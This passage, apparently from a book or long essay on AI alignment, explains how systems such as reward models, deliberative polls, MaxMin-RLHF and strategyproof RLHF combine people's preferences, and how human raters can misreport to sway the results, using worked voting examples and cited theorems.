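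Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously when one person estimates what another would want. He says that a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a superintelligent AI system, which he compares to a genie. He thinks a genie wouldn't help Fred if it explained why his wish was deadly and then granted it when he insisted. Yudkowsky may be right about deadly wishes, but dropping the rule for the most powerful systems leaves Fred with no protection if their estimate of him is wrong.

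### Deliberative polls on AI

Researchers can give people information and time to discuss it, then ask them again what they want, although nobody can observe an idealised self. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for this, called deliberative polling, in the late 1980s. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, a random, representative sample of the population first answers a poll on several issues. Participants then learn about the issues and discuss them, usually in small groups with a chance to question experts, and answer the poll again. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a role in changes to Mongolia's constitution.

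Meta has used this method to consult the public about AI. In October 2023, the company and Stanford University asked people what principles should guide how generative AI deals with its users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* gives the sample as 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A second forum on AI, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a third. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the participants as a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States. They discussed how people should use agents and where they found them most valuable.

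People's answers can change between two polls for reasons other than deliberation, such as a scandal in the news. In its full report on the 2023 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) therefore compares participants with a control group polled at the same two times. If support for a proposal rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, the estimated effect of taking part would be 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. The lab also compares the two groups' demographics and attitudes before the discussions, because people willing to spend hours talking about chatbots may differ from everyone else.

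Comparing the polls before and after can show that deliberation changed opinions, but not that it improved them. If the four investors discussed their fund for an hour and all switched to the $250 rule, they might have done so because somebody had drawn up the table, or only because David was the most confident speaker. The polls would look the same in either case. Organisers could help to distinguish the two by testing what participants know about the subject, and by polling them again some months later, since opinions based on a forgotten speech probably fade. They could also compare the small groups. If groups that start with similar opinions and hear the same facts end up with very different opinions, the outcome depends on how each conversation happened to go, which is a measurable form of Carlsmith's worry.

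The choice of question matters too. In 2024, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants discussed "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" The question assumes that agents should be proactive and personalised, as Meta's products might well be. Participants who preferred an agent that waits for instructions could presumably say so, but the question doesn't invite it. Meta also sponsored the 2023 forum, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that designed and ran it. Sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong, but a sponsor can influence which considerations people reflect on, and an AI system trained on their conclusions would inherit that influence.

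Deliberation is also expensive, so it can only involve a few people and a few questions. If the 503 participants in 2025 were evenly divided between the two countries, each country had about 250, enough to estimate its opinion to within roughly six percentage points. The participants might help decide a general rule, such as whether an agent should ask before spending money, but they couldn't compare the tens of thousands of responses that a reward model learns from. The millions of users who didn't take part also never agreed to be represented by people who have since changed their minds.

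The lab's parent institute, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, defends the method on a different ground. Its *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should have a say in its contents and be able to understand why it was adopted. On this view, deliberation is valuable even when no one can show that it improves people's opinions. But it would give users a real say only if the companies acted on the results, including those they disliked.

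### Taking people at their word

Ben's vote to empty the fund was a mistake, but anyone can check that he cast it. If the system misreads his vote, he can say so, and if he changes his mind, he can vote differently next year. He has neither safeguard when the system acts on an estimate of his considered preferences. Defenders of stated preferences can accept that people are sometimes wrong about what they want and still argue that these mistakes are usually easier to detect and correct than those of a system that acts on its own estimate.

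People may also want to decide for themselves even when the result is worse for them. In a different context, Harsanyi argues that moral duties shouldn't fill every hour of a person's life, and he gives free choice a value of its own, V. If the best option is worth W<sub>1</sub> and another is worth W<sub>2</sub>, a person may choose the second as long as W<sub>2</sub> + V is at least W<sub>1</sub>. We can apply the same reasoning to a vote. If the $250 rule were only slightly better for Ben, overruling him could do him more harm than good. But if the alternative is an empty fund, V would have to be very large to justify deferring to him, and the other three people's preferences would also count.

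Obeying a mistaken request and secretly overriding it are usually not the only options. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. The first two leave the decision with Fred and would correct his mistake just as well. Similarly, an AI system could show Ben the table and ask him to vote again. His second vote would be a stated preference that anyone could check, and it would probably be much closer to his considered one. The system could still mislead him by choosing which facts to show, so he would need some way to verify them.

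Giving people the facts and asking again works well when they lacked information, and time and discussion may help when they reasoned poorly. These methods do much less when people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. Jayamma could study her employer's accounts, discuss them with the other women at the kiln and still report that she has no complaint about her wages. A system that follows her stated preference will leave her wages unchanged. To justify raising them, its designers would need a reason that doesn't depend on what she says she wants.

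## Combining preferences: majorities, minorities and strength of feeling

Suppose ten people know exactly what they want, would still want it on reflection, and vote sincerely. A proposed policy would make six of them slightly better off, by 1 point each on some common scale, and the other four much worse off, by 5 points each. The policy wins by 6 votes to 4, even though the group gains 6 points and loses 20, a net loss of 14. This can happen because the votes record which outcome each person prefers but not how much that person stands to gain or lose.

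Any system that learns from several people needs an aggregation rule, a method that turns their reports into one decision or score. Koster and colleagues chose theirs explicitly when they trained Democratic AI to win as many predicted votes as possible. Chatbot developers often pool raters' comparisons and fit a single reward model, which applies an aggregation rule they didn't deliberately choose.

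### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under certain conditions it amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule in which people rank the options and each rank is worth a number of points. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three of five voters rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A:

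| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters (A, B, C) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters (B, C, A) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins, though A would beat both B and C by 3 to 2 in head-to-head votes.

The points a voter gives an option equal the number of other options they would choose it over. If all five voters compared every pair, B would win 7 of its 10 comparisons, A would win 6 and C would win 2. A reward model fitted to these results gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of voters will choose B over A, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce this group's choices exactly, and the closest fit gives B the highest score.

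This result isn't necessarily bad, since everyone ranks B first or second, while two people rank A last. The Borda count protected the minority here, but only because C was on the list. Nobody prefers C to B, yet if the developers had left C out, A would have won by 3 to 2. Developers and their starting model determine which responses raters compare, so they can influence the outcome without changing any ratings.

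The equivalence holds if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the reward model can give each option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Raters see some kinds of response far more often than others, and in the five-voter case A overtakes B if they see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A reward model also has to estimate scores for responses that nobody has compared. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, but a policy trained with a penalty for drifting depends on the gaps between them too.

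### Why more comparisons don't reveal strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

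Pooled training ranks options by their average benefit in some cases, such as when people's disagreements behave like random noise that is equally large for every option. The grant isn't such a case, because a few students care about it far more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because different benefits can produce the same comparisons. For example, if the four opponents among the ten voters each stood to lose half a point instead of 5, the policy would be worth 4 points to the group instead of −14, but the vote would still be 6 to 4.

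Real raters choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices give some information about strength of feeling. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the score gap grows, which makes strong and very strong preferences hard to tell apart. Increasing the gap from 5 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much people can lose from this. They give each person a utility for each response, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the person values it. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

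Gölz and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and let each person choose according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, with the same reliability β for everyone. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

At β = 10 this is about 5. More reliable raters make the limit worse because they waver less, and wavering is the only clue to how strongly they feel.

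The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 10, and 32 people in 100 value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 68 value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The 32 almost always choose A. The 68 have only a mild preference against it, so they still choose it in about 27% of comparisons. A therefore wins about half the time (32 + 18 = 50), and so does every other option. The comparisons don't distinguish A from the rest, so with many options a method will almost always pick something else. Yet A is worth 0.32 on average, and each of the others about 0.07.

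Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, twice the limit. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially as β rises. Gölz and colleagues explain this with a case in which raters mostly compare each of two ordinary responses with a third that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well, at the expense of the rare ones between the two ordinary responses. The penalty then keeps the policy away from the third response, so it chooses between the two ordinary ones, whose scores are the least accurate.

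An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the limit. Instead of giving each response a score, it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in direct comparisons. But this guarantee is about the average and doesn't protect minorities. If the five voters in the earlier example always answer according to their rankings, Nash learning chooses A every time, even though two of them rank it last.

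These are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how large the loss is for an ordinary chatbot. They do show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not remove it. Linking each person's answers might help. If each rater makes several comparisons, the limit applies only to methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other option. The standard methods fall in this group, but a more elaborate method might detect that the same people keep choosing A.

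Comparisons can lose information about how much a choice matters even when people don't disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat users' requests as voters and the model's ways of answering as candidates. Suppose a chatbot can either recommend a painkiller straight away or first ask what other medicines the user takes. In nine conversations out of ten the question is a minor nuisance, and in the tenth it prevents a dangerous combination. Even a rater who knows how every conversation turns out will prefer the immediate recommendation nine times out of ten. A system that learns only which answer won each comparison could easily drop the question, though asking it is much safer overall.

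This problem arises because the chatbot can't tell in advance which users need the question. Zhao and colleagues assume more generally that training only changes which of its existing strategies a model uses for each request, and that there are far more possible requests than strategies. Their main theorem is that for any starting model and any method of training on comparisons, even perfect and unlimited ones, there is some goal for which the result falls short of the best achievable. It falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

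The theorem proves that such goals exist, but not that they are common. To look for a realistic case, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which checked its own steps. An AI model acting as a rater preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, even though checking steps helps models solve hard problems. Human raters might judge differently. Developers could tell raters to reward checking, but only if the developers already knew it was useful.

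### How closely the policy follows the majority

Wojtowicz and colleagues (August 2026) describe pooled training in a way that looks more favourable to minorities. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, such as its length or formality, with weights that differ from person to person. Their main theorem shows that a single list of numbers, which they call a policy's impact, is then enough to calculate how much each person gains or loses from the policy. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least to arbitrary precision. Finding the policy with the highest total benefit is therefore a standard optimisation problem, to which a developer can add conditions such as a minimum benefit for every person.

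They also show that a model trained on pooled comparisons benefits each person as much, on average, as one that picks a random rater for each request and gives the answer that rater would choose. This requires training requests to resemble those in use. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% like them, about 40% of the answers would contain emojis.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model that gives each response as often as the fitted formula predicts people would choose it, while under the Borda result the best-scoring response should win every time. Both can hold because the outcome depends on λ, the weight of the drift penalty. A model that starts out using emojis half the time would match the predicted choices at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 it would avoid emojis about 98% of the time, as in the earlier example of self-driving cars. The minority's influence therefore depends partly on a technical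 setting that developers may have chosen for other reasons.

Even a policy that follows a random rater can serve people badly. If a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the policy will usually side with the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible total benefit. They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices, where the loss was limited. In the data on kidneys and food donations, people's preferences mostly pointed in the same direction and differed in strength.

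### Majority rule in the investment game

Koster and colleagues concede that Democratic AI could produce a "tyranny of the majority", in which the many use their votes to benefit at the expense of the few. But they consider the problem less serious in their game because they chose the endowments to resemble real income distributions, where disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones. A rule that served the majority would therefore serve the people who had started with less.

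This is a fair point about the game, but it depends on who happened to be in the majority. The ability to stop contributing also protected the richer player, who did stop under the rule trained on "rational" players. In a group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the fund grows to 25.6 coins if everyone contributes everything, and an equal split gives each player 6.4. If the three poorer players keep the whole fund, they get about 8.5 each, but this falls to 3.2 once the rich player stops contributing.

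Now suppose three players have 10 coins and one has 2. An equal split of the full fund pays 12.8 each. If the three rich players keep everything and the poor player stops contributing, the rich players still get 16 each, so they have no selfish reason to share. Koster and colleagues never tested a group like this, so the votes can't show how the method would treat a poor minority.

### Giving minorities a proportional share

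One remedy is to share out the decisions. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if 60% of raters dislike emojis and every request is voted on separately, that 60% will win every time. He suggests keeping track of how often each rater has got their way and giving more influence to those who have got it less often. Phragmén's rule, which dates from 1894, does this. It guarantees, for example, that if 30% of raters always agree on at least one option, they will approve of at least 30% of the decisions.

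Suppose three raters dislike emojis and two like them. Each answer costs 6 points, divided equally among the raters who wanted it, and the rule chooses the answer that would leave its supporters with the lowest running total:

| Request | Total per supporter if no emojis | Total per supporter if emojis | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | No emojis |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Emojis |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | No emojis |
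| 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie, say no emojis |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Emojis |

The majority gets its way three times and the minority twice. In preliminary tests using the Moral Machine's data on self-driving cars, Peters and his co-authors found that decisions made with proportional rules reflected several perspectives, while Borda-style voting and a single model trained on everyone's answers gave decisions closer to the majority's.

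The method needs data that developers may not have. They would have to record which rater made each comparison, and each rater can judge only a few of the requests. Peters also warns that the proportions could be lost when developers fit the reward model or train the policy. That seems quite likely when λ is small.

A more basic difficulty is that ratings mix taste with judgments of quality. If 10% of raters wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, they shouldn't get their way in 10% of the answers about those medicines. Getting their way in some decisions also doesn't protect people from serious harm. If three investors vote every year to give Clara nothing, a proportional rule would give Clara her way about one year in four, but a fixed right to a share would protect her every year.

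### Protecting whoever is worst off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. They prove that a single reward model, fitted to everyone's comparisons, serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from other people's. In their film review example, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

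Their method fits a separate reward model for each group. The data may not record who belongs to which group, so an algorithm alternates between sorting the comparisons into groups and refitting each group's model. Training then maximises the lowest group score. In the opening example, this would reject the policy under which four people lose 5 points each.

Maximising the lowest score can leave everyone except the worst-off much worse off. Suppose one policy gives 98 people 10 points each and two people 1 point each, while another gives all 100 people 2 points. The method selects the second policy, so 98 people lose 8 points each and two gain 1 each. It also protects only groups that appear in the data, and someone has to decide how many groups to look for. The rest of a group can still outvote a minority within it.

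Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would make that group look much better off without contradicting any of its choices. Identifying the worst-off group requires a common starting point and a common scale, which the comparisons don't supply.

A less extreme option is to guarantee each person a minimum benefit and maximise total benefit subject to that. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with estimated preferences for 2,387 people who had compared language models' responses. They measured each person's benefit against a model that picks between two responses at random. Some people were worse off than under this random model when training pooled everyone's preferences, and even under the policy with the highest total benefit. Setting a minimum kept everyone at or above it but reduced average benefit, and higher minimums reduced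 it further. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose minimum was hard to meet. These results are estimates from a model with only 15 features, not reports from people who had used the policies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method for developers who don't know what divides their raters. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one, and training can then use a score near the bottom of the range. They tested it on data from raters, some of whom were told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best version using these low scores did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at identifying helpful answers.

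That is useful when disagreement signals danger. But a cautious score is lower for any response that some raters dislike, even if others badly need it. For the college chatbot, information about the Pell Grant might score lower because most users would rather not see it.

### Separate models for separate groups

Developers could also train a different policy for each group, or even for each user, instead of looking for a compromise. Only people who like emojis would get them. This works well when the answer one person gets has little effect on anyone else. But it can't settle how Anna, Ben, Clara and David divide their profit, because all four have to live under the same rule.

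Separate models also need enough data about each group, which is hardest to get for small minorities. If the system guesses which group a person belongs to, it may give a low-income student the answers that high-income students prefer. And if a model learns from the approval of one user who likes flattery, there is no feedback from other raters to offset that preference.

### Asking how much people care

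The most direct way to get the missing information is to ask raters how much better one response is than another, or to have them flag answers that are especially bad. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory which suggests that relatively few such reports would keep the worst-case loss below a fixed limit, however many strategies there are. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would multiply the number of reports by four, while the worst-case loss from comparisons alone would grow about tenfold.

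The theorem assumes that the reports measure strength accurately and on a scale that means the same for everyone. But one rater's 7 may be another's 10, and people can exaggerate to gain influence. Sincere answers can mislead too. The widows near Calcutta who rarely described their health as poor would probably not have reported a strong wish for a doctor. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a system that gives full weight to extreme preferences could serve the people with the most extreme ones.

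Accurate information about how strongly people feel would have prevented the mistake in the opening example, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose a different policy gives six people 5 points each and takes 5 points from each of the other four. It wins the vote and raises the total by 10 points. The four who lose could still reasonably ask why they should be made worse off so that the others can gain, and knowing exactly how much everyone cares wouldn't answer that question.

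## Strategic voting: when people gain by misreporting

A system that gives more influence to people who care more also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Anna does this when she assigns the lowest possible rating to every sharing rule except her favourite. This is strategic voting, which means misreporting one's preferences to get a better outcome. A rule for combining reports is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

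People can also misreport a plain ranking. In the earlier group of five, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Under the Borda count, which pooled training on comparisons resembles, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. The three who want A can't give it any more points, but they can take points from B by claiming to like it least:

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
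| Everyone is sincere | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Two A-supporters report A over C over B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| All three do so, and both B-supporters report C over B over A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

A wins if two people lie, while one liar would only produce a tie. In the last row, the B-supporters try to stop A by putting C first, because they prefer C to A. C then wins, although all five people prefer B to C.

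An A-supporter can do this in training just by choosing C whenever the choice is between B and C. This answer doesn't look suspicious, because some raters might really prefer C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats raters as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers.

### Why almost every voting rule has this problem

Other voting rules share the Borda count's weakness. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, provided that at least three options can win, voters may rank the options in any order, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

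The proof assumes that a rule is strategyproof and shows that it must have a dictator. Suppose A wins, and Anna then changes her ballot without moving A below anything it used to be above. A must still win, because if B won instead, the rule would not be strategyproof. If her old ballot ranked B above A, a person with those opinions would gain by submitting the new ballot. If it ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a person with the new opinions would gain by submitting the old ballot.

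If everyone ranks A first and B last, A wins. If we then move B to the top of one ballot at a time, B wins by the end, so one voter's ballot must change the winner from A to B. With only two options, this is just the voter who completes the majority. With a third option, C, we can rearrange the other ballots so that everyone ranks C above B, which stops B from winning. That leads to a case where this voter ranks A first, everyone else ranks A last, and A still wins. Nobody else can move A any lower, so A wins whenever this voter ranks it first. The same argument works for the other options. Two voters can't both have this power, because they could rank different options first, so a single voter has it for every option.

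The theorem guarantees only that some combination of ballots rewards a lie. Such combinations may be rare, and a voter may not recognise one.

### Why players in the investment game had no reason to lie

Koster and colleagues avoided the problem by offering only two sharing rules and letting the votes set the odds of a lottery. Suppose a player expects to earn u<sub>A</sub> coins in the final rounds under rule A and u<sub>B</sub> under rule B, and k of the other three players vote for A. The player's expected earnings are

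voting for A: [(k + 1) × u<sub>A</sub> + (3 − k) × u<sub>B</sub>]/4

voting for B: [k × u<sub>A</sub> + (4 − k) × u<sub>B</sub>]/4

The difference is (u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub>)/4, which doesn't depend on k. If A would bring the player 8 more coins, a sincere vote earns them 2 more coins on average than voting for B, whatever the others do. A simple majority vote between two rules would also be strategyproof, but a player's vote would make no difference if the other three agreed. Under the lottery, every vote changes the odds, so players have more reason to think about how they vote.

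In 1977 Gibbard worked out which rules remain strategyproof when they can use chance. Each is equivalent to a lottery over simpler rules, in which either one person's ballot decides or only two fixed options can win. The investment game's lottery fits both descriptions because it had only two options and gave them the same odds as drawing one of the four ballots at random and following it.

Social choice theorists call such a draw random dictatorship. It remains strategyproof with any number of options, but it can miss a good compromise. Suppose each of four investors has a favourite rule that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a fifth rule is worth 0.9 to everyone. Nobody ranks the fifth rule first, so the draw never selects it, and each investor gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.9.

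The lottery also made sincere voting the best choice only for the four rounds that followed. The votes could help train the next version of the AI's rule, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know this may vote to steer it. A tail player who likes the AI's rule might vote against it to teach the system that tail players expect more. If the rule would bring her 2 extra coins in the final rounds, her protest vote would cost her half a coin on average. She would more than recover that if the vote raised her payout by 0.1 coins in each of ten later games.

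The players had little reason to try this, because Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part again (though they couldn't be sure that every player was new). But people who live under a tax system usually still live under it after it changes. They could also steer an AI system like this one through their behaviour. Its simulated players learn from real contributions, so a rich player could hold back coins to make the simulated rich players stop contributing when a rule takes too much.

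### Exaggerated ratings

Suppose five people say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. Their true numbers are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If the developer takes the mean, the result is 5.8, and the person who wants 2 can bring it down to 5.4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6, and reporting 0 doesn't change it. This person can move the median only by reporting a number above 6, which pushes it further from what they want.

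Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a general test that explains the difference. A strategyproof rule works as if it gave each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on what the others report. If the others report 5, 6, 7 and 9, the median's menu runs from 6 to 7, and someone who wants 2 gets 6, the nearest result on it. The mean's menu runs from 5.4 to 7.4, but this person gets 5.8 if they report honestly and could get 5.4 by reporting 0.

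If the mean decides the result and everyone exaggerates, the reports end up at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. The mean is then 6, and nobody can bring it closer to their own number by changing their report. The result has hardly changed, but a developer who looked at these ratings would see a group split between two extremes, even though most of the five wanted something near the middle.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule out the median here because this example limits the preferences people can have. Someone who wants a formality of 2, for instance, can't prefer 9 to 6. But the median can fit what people truly want less well than the mean does. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures this fit by the total squared distance between the result and what people truly want. The mean minimizes this total, while the median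 can make it up to twice as large. The total gets close to that limit when a large group divides almost evenly between two extremes, because the median is then the extreme that the slightly larger half wants.

Huang and colleagues extend this to linear regression, where a system predicts a number for each person from public facts about them, and each person wants their own prediction to be accurate. For a model with d adjustable coefficients, they found a strategyproof method whose squared error is at most d + 1 times the minimum. They also proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller factor without using randomness. Randomness can bring the factor below 2 if people's dislike of an error grows in proportion to its size, but it doesn't improve the guarantee if their dislike grows with the square of its size.

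### From one number to a whole policy

A chatbot's policy has many dimensions, and the median doesn't extend to them easily. Suppose three raters say how much an answer should emphasise sources, examples and warnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater wants 1 for a different feature and 0 for the other two. The median for each feature is 0, so nobody gets the feature they wanted. If all three falsely report one third for every feature, each median is one third, which is closer to what each rater wants. People can therefore gain by lying together, although none of them could gain by lying alone.

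An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) cites earlier work proving that even one person can sometimes gain by misreporting when this method is used.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead have people vote on each request separately. If there are two answers and the system counts only which one each person prefers, nobody can gain by exaggerating. They prove that this is strategyproof when people's preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features. But it works by ignoring how much people care, information that would have protected the minority with strong preferences in the previous section.

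They also find that pooled training, which can be equivalent on average to following a random rater, is strategyproof if each rater always makes the same choice between the same answers and all raters are equally likely to judge any given request. But a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer has the same problem as the Borda count.

Real raters do waver, which gives them another way to gain influence. Suppose Ben slightly prefers answers without emojis and would normally choose them 60% of the time. If he chooses them every time, the reward model treats his preference as strong. He has overstated how much he cares, even though each choice matches the kind of answer he prefers.

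### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage misreporting could do to training, and whether a better method could prevent it. In a simple case based on one of theirs, Anna cares only about brevity and Ben only about sources. The system estimates how much each answer is worth to each of them and chooses the one with the higher total:

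| Answer | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben | Total | Worth to Anna, as she reports it | Total with her report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly short, with some sources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Very short, with no sources | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Anna is honest, the system gives the first answer. If she pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, it gives the second, and she gains 0.25 while Ben loses 0.5. A rater can similarly manipulate the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which protects whoever is worst off, by pretending that an acceptable answer is worth nothing to them.

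In the worst case, one strategic rater can ruin the result for any number of honest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which this rater pretends to care intensely about a feature nobody values, because the answer they want has a lot of it. The system then switches from a policy that is nearly ideal for everyone else to one that is worth almost nothing to anyone, and the strategic rater gains only a tiny amount.

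Making the method strategyproof doesn't solve this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. With about 40 raters, as InstructGPT had, that would be 2.5%. They prove this by treating training as an election and applying Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, then Gibbard's result for rules that use chance. The loss occurs for much the same reason as in the example of the four investors, where drawing a ballot at random always missed the compromise that suited everyone.

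This limit assumes that raters could have any preferences and that the system could be choosing from any set of answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by assuming that a policy can have any combination of feature values. Their algorithm uses each rater's own comparisons to estimate how much that rater values each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each policy using the least favourable medians within those margins and picks the policy with the highest score.

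With exact estimates, no rater could gain by lying. If Anna wants more brevity, the most she can do is push the median towards brevity, and an honest report already does that. With imperfect estimates she might gain a little, but no more than roughly

constant × κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons give less information about the policies that training might produce. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves this limit.

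The loss in quality compared with the best policy is at most about √(d/k) + k × √(d/n), leaving out constants and a measure of how informative the comparisons are. Adding raters (k) reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons (n) to keep the second term from growing.

These guarantees probably apply to fewer cases than they seem to. The proof assumes that features vary independently, which they don't always do, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. It also assumes that the median of many people's preferences is close to their average, which isn't true when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 70 students give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −1 because they find it slightly annoying, and 30 give it a weight of +10 because they need it. The average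 weight is +2.3, so the best policy would include the information. The median is −1, and it would stay there with more students in the same proportions. In such a group, the algorithm could resist lies and still leave out the information the 30 students need.

Other proposals charge people for the loss their reports cause others. Ben loses 0.5 from Anna's lie, so charging her 0.5 would leave her with 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions older methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers directly. The simplest of these pay people for agreeing, which could discourage someone with an unusual opinion from reporting it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Someone who wants to influence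 a chatbot's politics might also accept a small financial loss to do so.

### Averaging moral preferences

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) also proposes averaging people's moral preferences. Its system uses about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars. It estimates how much weight each person gives to the features of an outcome, such as the victims' ages, and averages these weights into a single model.

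Feffer and colleagues examined this method in a simplified population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same moral priorities. They represent each person's priorities as an arrow of fixed length, so nobody gains influence by reporting bigger numbers. The average arrow points somewhere between the two groups' arrows, and its direction decides every case. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and everyone is honest. Their model then gives these results:

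| Decisions on which the groups disagree | Share of those that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| 17% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 83% | 12.5% |
| 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always gets less than its 30% share, and it gets least when the groups disagree most. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, averaging them mostly shortens the majority's arrow and barely turns it.

If people misreport, the minority can do even worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which each group settles on one report and neither could do better by changing it. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputed decisions. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists only if the groups disagree on less than about 86% of decisions. Beyond that,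 each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this can happen without people conspiring, as long as they know the size of each group and which way the average points. That is a lot to know, and real populations don't consist of two uniform groups. The results with honest reports are more worrying in practice because they don't depend on anyone's knowledge or strategy.

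Switching to a median wouldn't help this minority, because if the system takes the median of each weight separately, the majority wins every disputed decision even when everyone is honest. A random dictatorship would give the minority its full 30% on average and remove any reason to lie. But critics object that it leaves too much to chance, and few people would want a stranger chosen by lot to decide whom a car should hit.

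### How often people misreport

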